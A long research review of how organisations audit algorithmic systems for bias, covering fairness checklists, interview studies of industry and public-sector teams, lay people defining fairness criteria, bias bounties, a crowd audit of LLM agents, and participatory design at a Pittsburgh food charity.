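The paper demonstrates the procedure on two hypothetical products, a smile detector for photo booths and a screening tool for child abuse. It explains how an audit could work but gives no evidence that such an audit has reduced bias.

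### Checklists

A checklist, like the one pymetrics used before releasing its models, is an alternative that takes less work. Raji and colleagues recommend avoiding yes-or-no questions, which people can answer without thinking. For instance, "Describe how you tested for gaps between groups" is better than "Did you test for bias?"

Madaio, Stark and colleagues warned in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020) that people may misuse checklists that do not fit practitioners' needs, so they designed theirs with 48 practitioners from a dozen companies. Their *AI Fairness Checklist* advises teams to consider combinations of traits such as race, sex and age. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* adds in its summary of the study that a procedure alone cannot resolve conflicts between values. A bank, for example,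 could complete every item on the checklist and still have to choose between equal error rates and equally reliable predictions.

A general checklist may also be too vague for a particular product. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues later studied how practitioners adapt a checklist to their own work. Adapting it makes the questions more relevant but also lets a team drop the awkward ones.

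### What product teams reported

*Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) was the first systematic study of how commercial teams dealt with fairness. It drew on interviews with 35 people from 25 teams at 10 large companies and a survey of 267 practitioners. Only 21% of survey respondents said their team gave fairness a lot of priority or more, and 36% said their team gave it no priority.

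Of those who answered, 49% said their team had found a possible fairness problem, and 80% of the rest suspected that their team had missed some problems. Teams looked for security risks in advance but usually investigated unfairness only after a complaint. A software engineer said you learn of a problem "if someone raises hell online". Few teams could track their progress. Of the roughly 70 people asked, 23% said it was very accurate that their team had fairness metrics.

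Some checks worked. One team built a varied set of test images for software that writes captions, and found that it often labelled female doctors as nurses. The team replaced "doctor" and "nurse" with "healthcare professional", which removed the stereotype but made the captions less informative. Some teams tried another quick fix, blocking certain outputs or responses, but this harmed some groups of users.

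These figures probably make industry practice in 2018 look better than it was. Holstein and colleagues sought out teams whose products had received bad press and asked participants to pass on the invitation, so they may have reached unusually motivated people. Many others refused to take part, often because they feared their company's name would leak.

Many American hospitals and some lenders now check their models for bias. But *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), based on interviews with 26 practitioners across 23 countries, concludes that teams need to agree with stakeholders on definitions of fairness, ways to measure it and a formal process. The interviews show that these gaps persist, though the sample is too small to establish how common they are.

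### No data on protected traits

Many teams cannot compare groups because they do not know which group each person belongs to. Holstein and colleagues found that privacy law and school policies usually prevented companies making software for American schools from collecting pupils' race or sex. Some teams tried using demographic figures for a whole school or region instead, but each soon gave up for lack of time and money. Such figures can also be inaccurate for a product's users, who may differ from the rest of the school, for instance if only the gifted class has the product.

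A team working on automated hiring tried a tool that guessed applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, but decided not to use it because it was unreliable. If such a tool makes more errors for one group, it can hide a real gap between groups or create a false one, so someone would have to audit the tool as well.

The hypothetical bank could ask applicants to volunteer their ethnicity and let only the auditors see the answers. Researchers have proposed using encryption to enforce this limit. Holstein's interviewees thought the technology was at most half the problem, because someone would still have to persuade people that it was safe.

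Data on protected traits can also lead an organisation to cancel something useful. *Investigating algorithmic bias mitigation in the public sector* (Beresford, 2023) describes a case at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the benefits system. The department had planned a trial of extra support for people without certain educational qualifications. Analysts found that lacking the qualifications overlapped heavily with race, and the department cancelled the trial because it might treat racial groups unequally. Staff were unsure what equality law allowed. The check may have denied some help to the people it was supposed to protect.

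Beresford interviewed six people about one project at the department, then ran seven workshops for about 30 to 35 staff and interviewed seven of them afterwards. The department was a partner in the research, and Beresford's contacts there helped find participants. This arrangement gave Beresford unusual access but may have attracted staff who already cared about bias.

### Who chooses what to measure

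The loan model's auditors measured wrongful refusals, but applicants might care more about the interest rate or getting an explanation. A study at Kiva shows how many concerns a single measure can leave out. Kiva is an American non-profit through which individuals lend small sums, most often $25, to borrowers around the world. Its website recommends loans to lenders, and so influences which borrowers get money.

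Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, held three workshops with nine Kiva employees from five departments between December 2024 and June 2025. They sorted the employees' concerns using a theory from workplace research that distinguishes fair outcomes, fair procedures and fair treatment of people.

| Kind of justice | Concern at Kiva | Possible indicators |
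|---|---|---|
| Distributive (outcomes) | Which borrowers get funded? | Funding rates by region, type of loan and borrower; opinions on whether results are fair |
| Procedural (procedures) | How does the site order loans, and how much choice do lenders have? | Share of lenders who search for themselves; time left to fund each loan |
| Interactional (treatment) | Does the site portray borrowers with dignity and explain their loans clearly? | Features of photographs; amount and quality of information |

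Employees saw conflicts within each kind. A clear photograph of a smiling borrower helps lenders feel a connection, but it gives that borrower an advantage unrelated to need. If Kiva promotes loans that are nearing their deadline, it helps neglected borrowers but overrides lenders' choices. One employee described this as "playing God". Another suggested rotating loans through the best positions, as some farmers' markets do with stalls.

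Each workshop agreed on three main indicators. The most popular were lender "conversion", roughly the number of lenders who become regular users, and the funding rates of loans close to their deadline or target. Employees argued that regular lenders eventually help more borrowers. That is plausible, but any online business would want to raise conversion, and it could improve while one group of borrowers waited longer than everyone else.

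No borrowers or lenders took part. Employees who knew these groups spoke for them, because the researchers could not contact lenders for privacy reasons and borrowers live in many countries and speak many languages. Borrowers themselves might have chosen differently. Kiva had not yet built the dashboard of indicators, so the study cannot show whether the indicators would change any decision.

Staff can misjudge what people want. Beresford studied a Department for Work and Pensions trial of an online service that replaced some meetings between benefit claimants and their work coaches. A data scientist worried that claimants would lose valuable support, but Beresford cites research in which many claimants said these meetings harmed their mental health. The department asked claimants about the trial, but not about possible bias.

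### Checks that start too late

Beresford also studied AuroraAI, a Finnish finance ministry project to recommend public services to people based on events in their lives. Beresford chose it after looking for public projects with published ethics guidelines that covered bias. Interviews with six people on the project showed that the team had not had time to put much of its guidance into effect, although the project had seemed likely to be a model of good practice. Beresford then interviewed seven outside specialists to learn about good practice elsewhere.

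A member of AuroraAI's ethics committee said it took him several attempts to persuade senior staff to create it. By the time they agreed, they had already settled the main goals and technologies, and he wondered what the committee could still influence. A senior manager said an ethics group "shouldn't be like a rock in the shoe". One employee who worked with the data wanted the committee to explain why an algorithm was biased and suggest a practical fix, but found its advice hard to act on. The committee was asking whether the project should collect so much data at all, and changing the algorithm could not resolve that question.

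At the British department, a team of data scientists and a team of policy analysts worked on the online trial. Each was careful not to intrude on the other's work. The policy team handled the ethics application, and the data scientists were not sure they had seen all of its early documents. Following Brookings' advice to combine different kinds of expertise therefore requires both people from several departments and someone to make sure they discuss the same risks.

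Contact with front-line staff did expose one problem. The analysts noticed that the trial's two comparison groups had become unbalanced, but they could not tell why from the data alone. They then learned that some work coaches had skipped the entry questionnaire for people they thought obviously unsuitable, such as those who struggled with English.

Beresford attributes much of the neglect of bias to pressure on staff to deliver working technology quickly. But the same department could take up to six months to approve and deliver data for a project, partly because of its data protection checks. Officials evidently accepted long delays when they regarded a check as a legal duty. Staff neglected bias checks at least partly because they did not have to finish them before continuing the work.

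Most of Holstein's interviewees said their companies did not generally reward work on fairness, and they often did it in their own time. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2021) warns that teams may misuse or ignore tools that do not fit their routines and incentives. Brookings suggests publicly recognising companies with good practices, but recognition is a weak incentive for a product manager facing a launch deadline, and it may go to the companies whose paperwork looks best.

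### Whether organisations can check themselves

The best argument for internal review is that employees have access that outsiders lack. Raji and colleagues point out that outsiders can often test only a system's outputs, while employees can examine the training data and earlier versions of the model. Employees can also act before anyone is harmed. If someone at the company behind the care algorithm had asked at the start why it predicted spending, the company could have changed the target before any hospital used it.

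Companies sometimes act on the bias they find in their own systems. According to Brookings, Amazon stopped using a recruiting tool after discovering that it marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and those of graduates of women's colleges.

The main objection to internal audits is that the auditors work for the organisation they are judging. Raji and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and warn that audits can become a way to protect a company's reputation. One of them, Timnit Gebru, later co-wrote a paper on the risks of large language models. Beresford recounts that Google managers asked Gebru to withdraw it and that her employment ended after a meeting about the dispute. Employees who saw this happen had reason to be careful about unwelcome findings, even though the paper was not a product audit.

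Secrecy makes the conflict worse, because outsiders cannot tell a thorough check from a superficial one. Beresford reports that by 2023 the Department for Work and Pensions had refused repeated requests for details of its algorithms for detecting benefit fraud. An organisation can also, without hiding anything, choose a question whose answer makes it look good. For example, employees of pymetrics reported an average across its models instead of results for each position.

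A sensible compromise is to give outsiders access and commit to responding to their findings. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania commissioned an independent evaluation of a tool that scores children's risk of removal from their homes, and also sought separate research on discrimination. The findings in 2017 included differences in error rates between racial groups. The county considered these differences when it rebuilt the tool, and introduced the new version in November 2018. Brookings presents this as a success for third-party auditing but does not say whether the differences shrank.

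The interview studies are good evidence of what hinders employees, since people in several kinds of organisation report similar obstacles. But they too provide little evidence that removing an obstacle makes decisions fairer, because the researchers recorded what people said about their work and did not measure disparities before and after a check.

A large company could test this by introducing internal audits in a randomly chosen half of its product teams first, then having an outsider measure the gaps between groups in every team's products a year later. The outsider would need data on protected traits, which many of the teams do not have.

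## What happens when lay people are asked to define fairness or find bias

Kiva's employees chose indicators of fairness for borrowers who were not consulted. Other researchers have asked such questions of people outside the organisation, most of whom have no training in AI, for two main reasons. First, choosing a fairness criterion is a value judgement, on which statisticians have no special authority. Second, lay people may know of harms that experts have missed. An expert who tests a system by simulating users of different races or sexes must decide beforehand which traits to vary, and *Empire Amplifier* (2026) points out that this can miss unexpected kinds of bias.

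### Ways of asking

Researchers have asked lay people about fairness in four main ways.

| What participants do | What researchers can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Judge single decisions as fair or unfair | Which decisions people object to | Many different rules fit the same judgements |
| Rate or choose between whole models | Which results people prefer | The answers depend on which models are on offer |
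| Choose among existing fairness measures | Which of the experts' definitions people favour | People must understand the measures, and may want something else |
| Build their own criterion | What people would measure if they were free to choose | It takes a long time and usually needs an expert's help |

Answers about fairness can depend heavily on the question, as an experiment with hypothetical cancer-detection models shows. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 85 people, most of whom knew something about machine learning. In one question, a model trained only on patients of race A was right 88% of the time, and a model trained only on patients of race B was right 78% of the time. Participants rated the fairness of three possible final systems: one that was right 88% of the time for both races, one that was right 83% for both, and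 one that stayed at 88% for race A and 78% for race B.

When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred equal accuracy in the final system. When the separate models differed by ten points, the system that kept the gap got the highest average rating. This is odd, because a system that is right 88% of the time for everyone is better for race B and no worse for race A. The evidence that participants preferred the unequal system to the equal one was fairly weak, but they clearly did not insist on equality. Tong and colleagues suggest that people treated the separate models' accuracy as a baseline. Some may also have doubted that 88% for both races was possible.

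Participants also seemed to consider why the gap existed. They had no clear preference when the race with better results also had more training data, which could explain its advantage. When the race with less data had better results, they more clearly preferred to keep the gap. A rule such as equal error rates doesn't account for causes, so people who care about them may reject it in some cases and accept it in others.

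### Choosing among the experts' measures

In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026; first released in September 2025) gave lay people the choices experts usually make. They recruited 30 people with no AI training and spent nearly two hours with each. Participants examined a model that rates loan applicants as good or bad credit, trained on the old German Credit data. They decided which of its 20 inputs it should not discriminate on, chose a fairness measure for each, and set the largest departure from perfect fairness they would accept.

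| | Usual expert practice, according to the study | What participants chose |
|---|---|---|
| Traits to protect | Age and sex, sometimes foreign-worker status | Six inputs each on average; at least one person chose each input except the size of the loan |
| Measures | Often one for every trait, commonly statistical parity | Different measures for different inputs in 20 of 26 cases; nobody chose statistical parity |
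| Acceptable departure from fairness | 10% to 20% | Mostly below 6% |

Participants often wanted to protect characteristics that discrimination law does not cover. Fifteen of the 26 people in the final analysis chose whether an applicant had a telephone in their name, which one of them called "just nonsense" as a basis for a decision, and twelve chose the number of dependants.

The comparison with experts is limited because no experts did the same task. The description of expert practice comes from published work, in which laws, company habits and the difficulty of the calculations limit what experts can do. The strict limits are also hard to interpret, because participants chose the most unfairness they would tolerate, from 0% to 100%, and a lower number had no downside for them. A bank that tried to meet a 3% limit might have to refuse more borrowers who would have repaid, or make more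 bad loans. People might still want the strict limit if they knew that, but participants were not shown the trade-off. The percentages also mean different things for different measures, as Luo, Nakao and colleagues acknowledge.

Counterfactual fairness was the most popular measure, with 31 of 128 choices. In this study it meant changing one fact about an applicant, such as sex, while leaving everything else the same, and checking whether the prediction changed. This is much weaker than the original definition, which also changes whatever group membership causes. A model that never receives an applicant's sex passes the weaker check automatically, even if it relies on proxies for sex. The hospital care algorithm would have passed it for race for the same reason. Participants often chose this measure to remove the influence of irrelevant traits, but it may not have done so.

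The analysis left out four of the 30 people. These four thought a fair model judged applicants by their ability to repay, and they cared about which inputs it used, not how its outcomes compared across groups. Leaving them out made sense for a study of outcomes, but it means the findings describe people who had accepted the experts' framing of the question.

### Writing a criterion from scratch

Several of the same researchers then removed that restriction in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026). They worked with 18 people for about 95 minutes each, again on credit rating. Each participant first explained in ordinary language what fairness meant to them. A researcher then described eight existing measures as examples, and the participant built criteria on screen by choosing inputs, groups and conditions from menus. When the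 software could not express an idea, the researcher helped make it precise, asked the participant to confirm it and wrote the code on the spot. Participants could then see whether the model met their criteria.

They produced 47 criteria.

| Kind of criterion | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An existing measure | 15 | Among people with good credit, unskilled workers get a good rating as often as everyone else |
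| Several existing measures together | 8 | Changing an applicant's sex never changes the rating, and equal shares of men and women get a good rating |
| A new measure of outcomes | 6 | Among people with bad credit and short loans, foreign workers wrongly get a good rating as often as others |
| A rule about inputs | 18 | Credit history counts for more than anything else, and sex and age count for nothing |

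The software could turn such a sentence into a formula. The example about unskilled workers becomes

P(rated good | good credit, unskilled) = P(rated good | good credit, other job)

where P is a probability and the conditions after the bar say whom to count. If 80 of 100 creditworthy skilled workers get a good rating and only 60 of 100 creditworthy unskilled workers do, the model misses the target by 20 percentage points.

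Some participants drew on their own lives. One said, "I'm an immigrant. I was rejected before for that reason", and wanted to protect applicants from bias over nationality or race. More participants, 13 of the 18, tried to imagine what could go wrong for other people.

Rules about inputs were the most common kind, although the earlier study had set such views aside. More than half of these rules banned certain inputs. Such bans often fail to make results more equal because other inputs act as proxies. But people can object to an input for other reasons. An applicant might find it insulting for a bank to judge them by their sex or telephone, even if removing that information would change no one's rating. An auditor who measures only outcomes would not address that complaint.

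The criteria can also conflict. For example, one participant wanted a change of sex to make no difference and equal shares of men and women to get good ratings. A model that ignores sex meets the first demand, but if the men in the data have higher savings, a larger share of men will probably get good ratings. Giving women extra points would meet the second demand but break the first. The bank could perhaps meet both by giving savings less weight, though the model would then be somewhat less accurate. Participants seemed willing to compromise when they had to. Thirteen set rules for combining their criteria, and only two of those required a fair system to meet every one.

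The eighteen people showed that people without AI training can, with help, produce criteria precise enough for a computer to check. A menu of the usual measures would leave out much of what they care about. However, a group of eighteen is too small to show what the public wants.

### Whether people understand the measures

Participants in that study averaged 88.9 out of 100 on a final multiple-choice test. A stricter test of another tool had much less encouraging results. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built FairAware, a website that shows how fairly a program suggests vacancies to job seekers. For each group of candidates, it gives four measures, including the impact ratio, and combines them into an overall score using weights that users can adjust. The researchers invented 10,000 candidates and gave women and people over 53 fewer skills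 on average, so they knew which groups the tool should flag.

The participants were 35 human-resources (HR) employees and 35 job seekers, who spent about 70 minutes online, including about 17 on tasks with FairAware. In one task they picked a trait and named the group that fared worst. Forty-two of the 70 named the right group. Fourteen gave unclear answers, typically naming the trait ("gender") instead of the group ("female"), and only four named the wrong group. But FairAware marks good and bad scores in traffic-light colours, so people could often find the right group without knowing what the scores meant.

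Many participants did not know how the tool and its measures worked. On a nine-question test, the median score was 39.6% after a tutorial of about nine minutes, before the tasks, and 43.2% after them. HR employees did no better than job seekers. Participants were more likely to find the worst-off group if they spent longer on the task, but not if they understood the measures better.

Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. Verheyden and colleagues found that how well people felt they understood the tool had a correlation of 0.26 with their test scores and 0.51 with how familiar they said they already were with fairness measures (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). An organisation that asks participants whether everything is clear may therefore learn mainly who has seen the vocabulary before.

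The two tests are not directly comparable. In the credit study, a researcher sat with each person and explained the measures, and the questions were multiple choice. Six of FairAware's nine questions required written answers, which are harder. Before the tasks, 40 people picked the correct definition of the impact ratio from a list, but 16 of them scored nothing when asked to explain it in their own words, though they could still see the list. FairAware's test also gave 72% of its points for understanding the tool's overall score, a score that no other system uses. A low mark could partly reflect a confusing website. Nobody has yet produced a validated test of how well people understand fairness measures.

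### Should informed opinions count for more?

Verheyden and colleagues recommend giving more weight to participants who understand the measures when combining lay opinions into a policy. They have in mind schemes such as WeBuildAI, which turns people's preferences into a shared decision rule. Otherwise, confident people with mistaken ideas could mislead the group.

The worry is reasonable. FairAware includes a measure called consistency, which checks whether similar individuals get similar results. A participant who wants to protect women might choose it in the mistaken belief that it compares women with men. Taking that choice at face value would not respect what the participant wanted.

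Weighting opinions by test scores could silence the people the consultation was supposed to hear. If ten participants score 60% and ten score 30%, and their votes count in proportion, the higher scorers have twice as much say. The lower scorers may include people with little schooling or a different first language, and a biased system may harm these people most. In the FairAware study, weighting would not have shifted much power from job seekers to HR employees, because the two groups had similar scores. However, everyone in the study was fluent in English and had a good record in online studies. Scores would probably vary more among all the people who claim a welfare benefit, for example.

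The study gives little reason to trust the weights. Participants with higher scores were no better at finding the worst-off group, the only task with a known answer. Some people also lost points for being hesitant. One participant, whose other answers were insightful, declined to explain a choice because they were unsure of it. Weighting votes by these scores would give bolder people more influence, even though the weights were meant to guard against misplaced confidence.

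A comprehension test is better used to find out who needs more explanation, as the researchers also suggest. If most people fail, the organisers should improve the explanation before counting votes. They should also ask about values and formulas separately. Whether it is worse to turn away a reliable borrower or to lend to an unreliable one is a question of values, and a high test score gives nobody extra authority on it. An expert can work out which formula matches the answer, show participants what it would do to particular applicants, and ask if that is what they meant. This takes more time than a vote, but participants don't all have to learn statistics.

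### Everyday users as auditors

People can notice that something is wrong without knowing any fairness measure. In 2020 many Twitter users complained that the site's automatic photo cropping was racially biased. The company analysed the tool and partly withdrew it, as Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025) recount in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*. Researchers call this kind of discovery an everyday audit. According to *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), ordinary users find failures that experts overlook, especially those that occur only in particular contexts or unexpected uses.

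Image cropping suited everyday audits because users could see the results, try other photographs and show each other what happened. A person passed over by a bank or hospital sees only their own case, so no patient could have spotted the care algorithm's bias. Everyday audits are therefore most useful for systems whose outputs many people can see.

Some tools help users test more than they could by hand. With IndieLabel, a person labels a small sample of the texts that a program classifies. The tool then uses the answers of people with similar views to estimate how that person would label the rest, so the user can look for places where the program's labels differ from their own. Systems that generate text or images are harder to audit this way because the number of possible requests is practically unlimited, and users have to think up harmful content themselves instead of reviewing what already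 exists.

Which users take part also matters. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study with teachers in Hawai'i, notes that companies tend to recruit users through websites that pay people for online tasks, which may not be the most productive approach. A teacher in Honolulu could spot a false claim about Hawaiian history that a worker elsewhere would accept. Few tools are built around the knowledge of a specific community.

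### Paying people to find bias

A bias bounty is a competition that pays outsiders for reporting bias. It is modelled on the rewards software companies pay for reports of security flaws. Kucenko and colleagues searched for programmes up to November 2024 and found five, all run by American organisations.

| Organiser | Year | Main task | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 2021 | Show harms caused by its cropping tool | $7,000 |
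| Bias Buccaneers, a non-profit | 2022 | Build a model that labels faces by skin tone, sex and age | $16,000 |
| US Department of Defense | 2024 | Find biased answers from a language model | $24,000 |
| Bugcrowd, a security company | 2024 | Find bias in clients' language models | Varies |
| Humane Intelligence, a non-profit | 2024 | Three contests, on harmful prompts, extremist images and tree planting | About $10,000 each |

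Twitter was the only company to offer a bounty for bias in its own product. Several of the other contests were closer to programming competitions than to searches for harm, because participants mainly had to build models.

Few lay people have won bias bounties. The Defense Department's contest required no coding, but a security professional won it. He found that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to treat senior officers as male. Most winners of the other contests had backgrounds in engineering, data science or similar fields. This may be because technical people are better at finding bias, or because the rules rewarded technical work. Twitter, for instance, asked for code that reproduced each problem.

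The way organisers calculate rewards can also steer people away from looking for harms to small groups. Twitter gave higher scores for harms that affected more users. The Algorithmic Justice League, a research and campaign group, objected that this discourages people from looking for harms to groups such as trans people.

Kucenko and colleagues describe a more mathematical proposal by Globus-Harris and colleagues. A participant submits a group for which the model does badly, along with a better model for that group. The organiser tests the submission on data the participant has not seen. If it works, the system uses the new model for that group and the old one for everyone else, so the group gains and nobody loses accuracy. A similar difficulty arises because the reward depends on the size of the group as well as the size of the improvement. Cutting the error rate from 30% to 20% in a group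 that makes up a tenth of the population lowers the overall error rate by one percentage point. The same cut in a group a tenth of that size lowers it by only a tenth of a point, although each person in the group benefits just as much. The organiser could correct for this with a minimum reward. Like the search for a less discriminatory model, the method cannot correct a badly chosen target.

Another problem is that the company usually decides which system people may test, what counts as harm and what happens afterwards. Critics complained that Twitter chose a fairly unimportant tool that it had already partly withdrawn, while the algorithms that select posts and advertisements stayed closed. Participants in a workshop on queer people's experiences wanted communities to run bounties themselves, partly because companies have little incentive to act on the reports. Kucenko and colleagues do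 not report that any bounty led to a correction.

### A crowd audit of AI agents

Computers can search for possible bias on a scale that volunteers cannot match, while people judge what matters. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*. Agents based on large language models can now book, buy and send messages on a person's behalf. An agent might assume from a user's race that they would rather phone a clinic than book online. Each such choice may do little damage, but the effects could add up.

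The researchers took 268 activities from an official survey of how Americans spend their time and paired each with race, gender identity and political ideology, making 804 pairs. For each pair, the model GPT-5.4 wrote a scenario with two reasonable options. It then role-played 20 characters from each group, and each character chose an option. The researchers measured bias as the gap between the group that chose an option most often and the group that chose it least often. In one case, only 5 of 20 very conservative characters completed the census online, while every character in the other ideological groups did, a gap of 75 percentage points.

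The researchers kept only scenarios in which the gap was statistically significant. When a scenario failed, the model could try again up to three times, using the previous gap as a guide. After the researchers removed scenarios that were incoherent or hinted at the trait, 506 cases remained. These cases can't be used to estimate how common bias is, because the researchers searched for biased cases and discarded the others. Repeated attempts also raise the risk of false alarms, since with four tries at the usual 5% threshold, a pair with no real bias has up to a 19% chance of producing a significant gap. But when the researchers repeated 306 cases with two other models, the groups came out in the same relative order more than 92% of the time, so chance probably explains only a minority of the cases.

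Next, 500 American adults compared pairs of those 306 cases and chose which case in each pair deserved review first, making 8,010 choices in all. When different people saw the same pair, they agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

A useful ranking can still come out of such weak agreement. Suppose 62% of people would choose one case and 38% the other. Two people picked at random then agree with a probability of 0.62² + 0.38², or about 53%. Yet a vote among 50 people would nearly always favour the same case. The researchers gave every case i a score s(i), with the chance of choosing case i over case j equal to

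exp(s(i)) / [exp(s(i)) + exp(s(j))]

and found the scores that best fitted all the choices. Each case had appeared in about 52 comparisons. Thirty-six cases scored clearly above average and 34 clearly below. Randomly shuffled choices produced 17 such cases on average, so perhaps a quarter of the 70 are flukes, but most reflect something that people shared.

Lay people's priorities differed from those of a conventional audit. The size of the gap mattered only for political ideology. People gave higher priority to decisions with serious consequences and to cases where every member of a group made the same choice. The type of activity explained just 6.4% of the variation, and 16 of the 17 types included at least one high-priority case. An auditor who looked only at areas such as hiring and health would miss some cases that people wanted reviewed.

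The written explanations show a serious weakness, which is that a crowd of this kind is less likely to report a stereotype the more widely people believe it. In one scenario, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant objected that this made women look scared, while another thought it "definitely fits". In 28 of the 451 explanations, people set a case aside because the difference seemed realistic, and in 13 they defended a difference with a stereotype of their own. Others objected to a result because it contradicted a stereotype. One objected to a case in which men called carers more often than women did, because "Women are more attentive to children's needs for sure".

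Cases about gender identity got the lowest priority. In one scenario, every non-binary character made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one, and participants ranked that case 276th of 306. The case may well be trivial, but the characters repeatedly chose privacy in this way, and an average over 500 people gives little weight to the few who might recognise a harmful pattern. Alexander and colleagues recommend recording disagreements alongside the ranking and recruiting people from the groups concerned. An organisation could also let each group put a few cases forward for review, whatever their average rank.

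### Volunteers with nothing at stake

All the participants in these experiments were volunteers, and most got a small payment or voucher. Those in the crowd audit got $3 for about ten minutes. None had a real loan or job that depended on the answer. In both credit studies, the researchers avoided telling participants how the model would rate them, because people tend to think a system is fairer when it favours them. This makes their judgements more impartial, but it also removes the personal stake that distinguishes decision subjects from the rest of the public. Someone whose loan application has just been refused may care less about how fairness is defined than about getting an explanation and having the decision reviewed.

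People's first answers may also change. Ten of the 26 people who chose among existing measures reordered their priorities before the session ended, and nobody asked them again a month later. Someone who has lived with a system for a year may have different complaints from someone who has just read a description of it.

Short experiments are good at showing what people can do and where a tool confuses them. They can also reveal concerns, such as the telephone, that experts had not considered. They are much weaker evidence of which criterion people would accept in practice. To find that out, a bank could show actual applicants how many loans, mistaken refusals and unpaid debts each criterion would produce, ask them to choose, and ask again after they learned whether they got a loan. The bank would also have to promise to act on the answers, or applicants would have little reason to think hard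 about them.

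## What case reports show about affected people helping to design systems

In a few places, people with a stake in an algorithmic system have helped to design it or had a say in whether to use it. The evidence is mostly case reports, often written by the researchers who ran the project. These reports can show in detail what participants changed, but they rarely include a comparable system built without participants.

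### Degrees of participation

Participation can mean anything from receiving a leaflet to holding a veto. Arnstein (1969), writing about American urban planning, arranged the possibilities on eight rungs in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*. She did not count the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, as participation. She called the next three (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism, because officials keep the right to decide. Citizens have power only on the top three rungs.

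| Degree | Arnstein's rungs | What it could mean for a city's welfare-fraud model |
|---|---|---|
| Being informed | Informing | The city tells claimants that it uses the model |
| Being consulted | Consultation, placation | Claimants give their views or sit on an advisory panel, and the city decides |
| Sharing decisions | Partnership | Claimants and the city negotiate the inputs and the threshold |
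| Holding control | Delegated power, citizen control | Claimants have most of the seats on the body that approves or rejects the model |

A project called a "co-design workshop" could belong on almost any rung of the ladder. It is more useful to ask who was invited, at what stage, what they could change and whether they could say no. A high rung also doesn't guarantee a good result, because the ladder ranks only how much power participants have. A panel of patients with full control over the hospital care algorithm could still have chosen to have it predict spending.

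### A food charity's algorithm built from votes

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and caterers. An employee assigns each donation to an organisation such as a food pantry or shelter, and a volunteer drives it there. On busy days each employee had more than 100 donations to place and often chose whatever was convenient, so 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would spread the food more evenly. But donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so sending food to the neediest places can mean longer drives.

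For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues spent a year helping the people involved to settle that trade-off. They began with 23 participants: three employees, eight representatives of recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. The inputs came from earlier interviews and included travel time, poverty in the area, the number of people an organisation served and how recently it had received food. The researchers left out addresses and types of organisation because these could hint at the race, sex or age of the people served and invite prejudice.

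Each participant looked at 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary organisations and chose which one in each pair should get the food. Software used these choices to estimate how much weight the person gave to each input. It could then score any organisation by multiplying each input by its weight and adding up the results. Fifteen participants also wrote their own rule by awarding points for each input. After seeing where their rule and the learned model disagreed, ten kept the learned model and five kept their own rule.

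The method of asking people for their preferences influenced their answers. One employee favoured poorer areas when she wrote a rule, but gave more weight to travel time when she compared pairs, because the pairs reminded her of her daily work. She chose the model based on the pairs because she found it more realistic.

For every donation, each finished model ranks all the eligible organisations, and the software combines the rankings by the Borda voting rule. If there are m organisations, the one a model ranks first gets m − 1 points, the second gets m − 2, and so on down to 0. Here is an invented example with three people and four organisations.

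| | Employee's model | Recipient's model | Volunteer's model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Pantry | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Soup kitchen | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Youth club | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The pantry wins, although two of the three models rank the shelter first. The Borda rule uses whole rankings, so the volunteer's low ranking of the shelter, perhaps because it is far away, counts heavily.

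However, all but one of the participants thought that votes should depend on a group's role instead of being equal. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to employees, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. With those weights, the shelter in the example gets 3 × 46 + 3 × 24 = 210 points and the pantry gets 2 × 46 + 2 × 24 + 3 × 19 = 197, so the shelter wins. Since only three employees took part, each had about 15 votes in 100, five times as many as each representative of a recipient organisation. An employee also makes the final choice from the twelve organisations with the most points.

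### What the votes changed

Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on records of 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared its first choices with what employees had actually done.

| | Employees' choices | Algorithm's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between organisations (0 = all get the same, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
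| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread donations more evenly and sent more of them to poor areas, without making drives longer. But these results came from a simulation in which organisations could not turn food away and volunteers could not decline trips.

It also doesn't show that participation caused the improvement. Any program that considered all 380 organisations and gave some weight to poverty might have done better than an overworked employee relying on memory. Even choosing at random among eligible organisations would have been more equal, with an inequality score of 32, though it would not have favoured poor areas. To isolate the effect of participation, the researchers would have needed a second algorithm with weights chosen by engineers alone.

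The effect on trust is better documented. In the final interviews, all the participants said that the charity's openness to different groups made both the algorithm and the charity seem fairer and more trustworthy. Eight became more sympathetic towards the charity, some because they had discovered how hard the choices were. But one volunteer, who still thought the algorithm fair, trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its employees gave to poverty and access to fresh food. Employees had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but learned from the volunteers' models that many did not.

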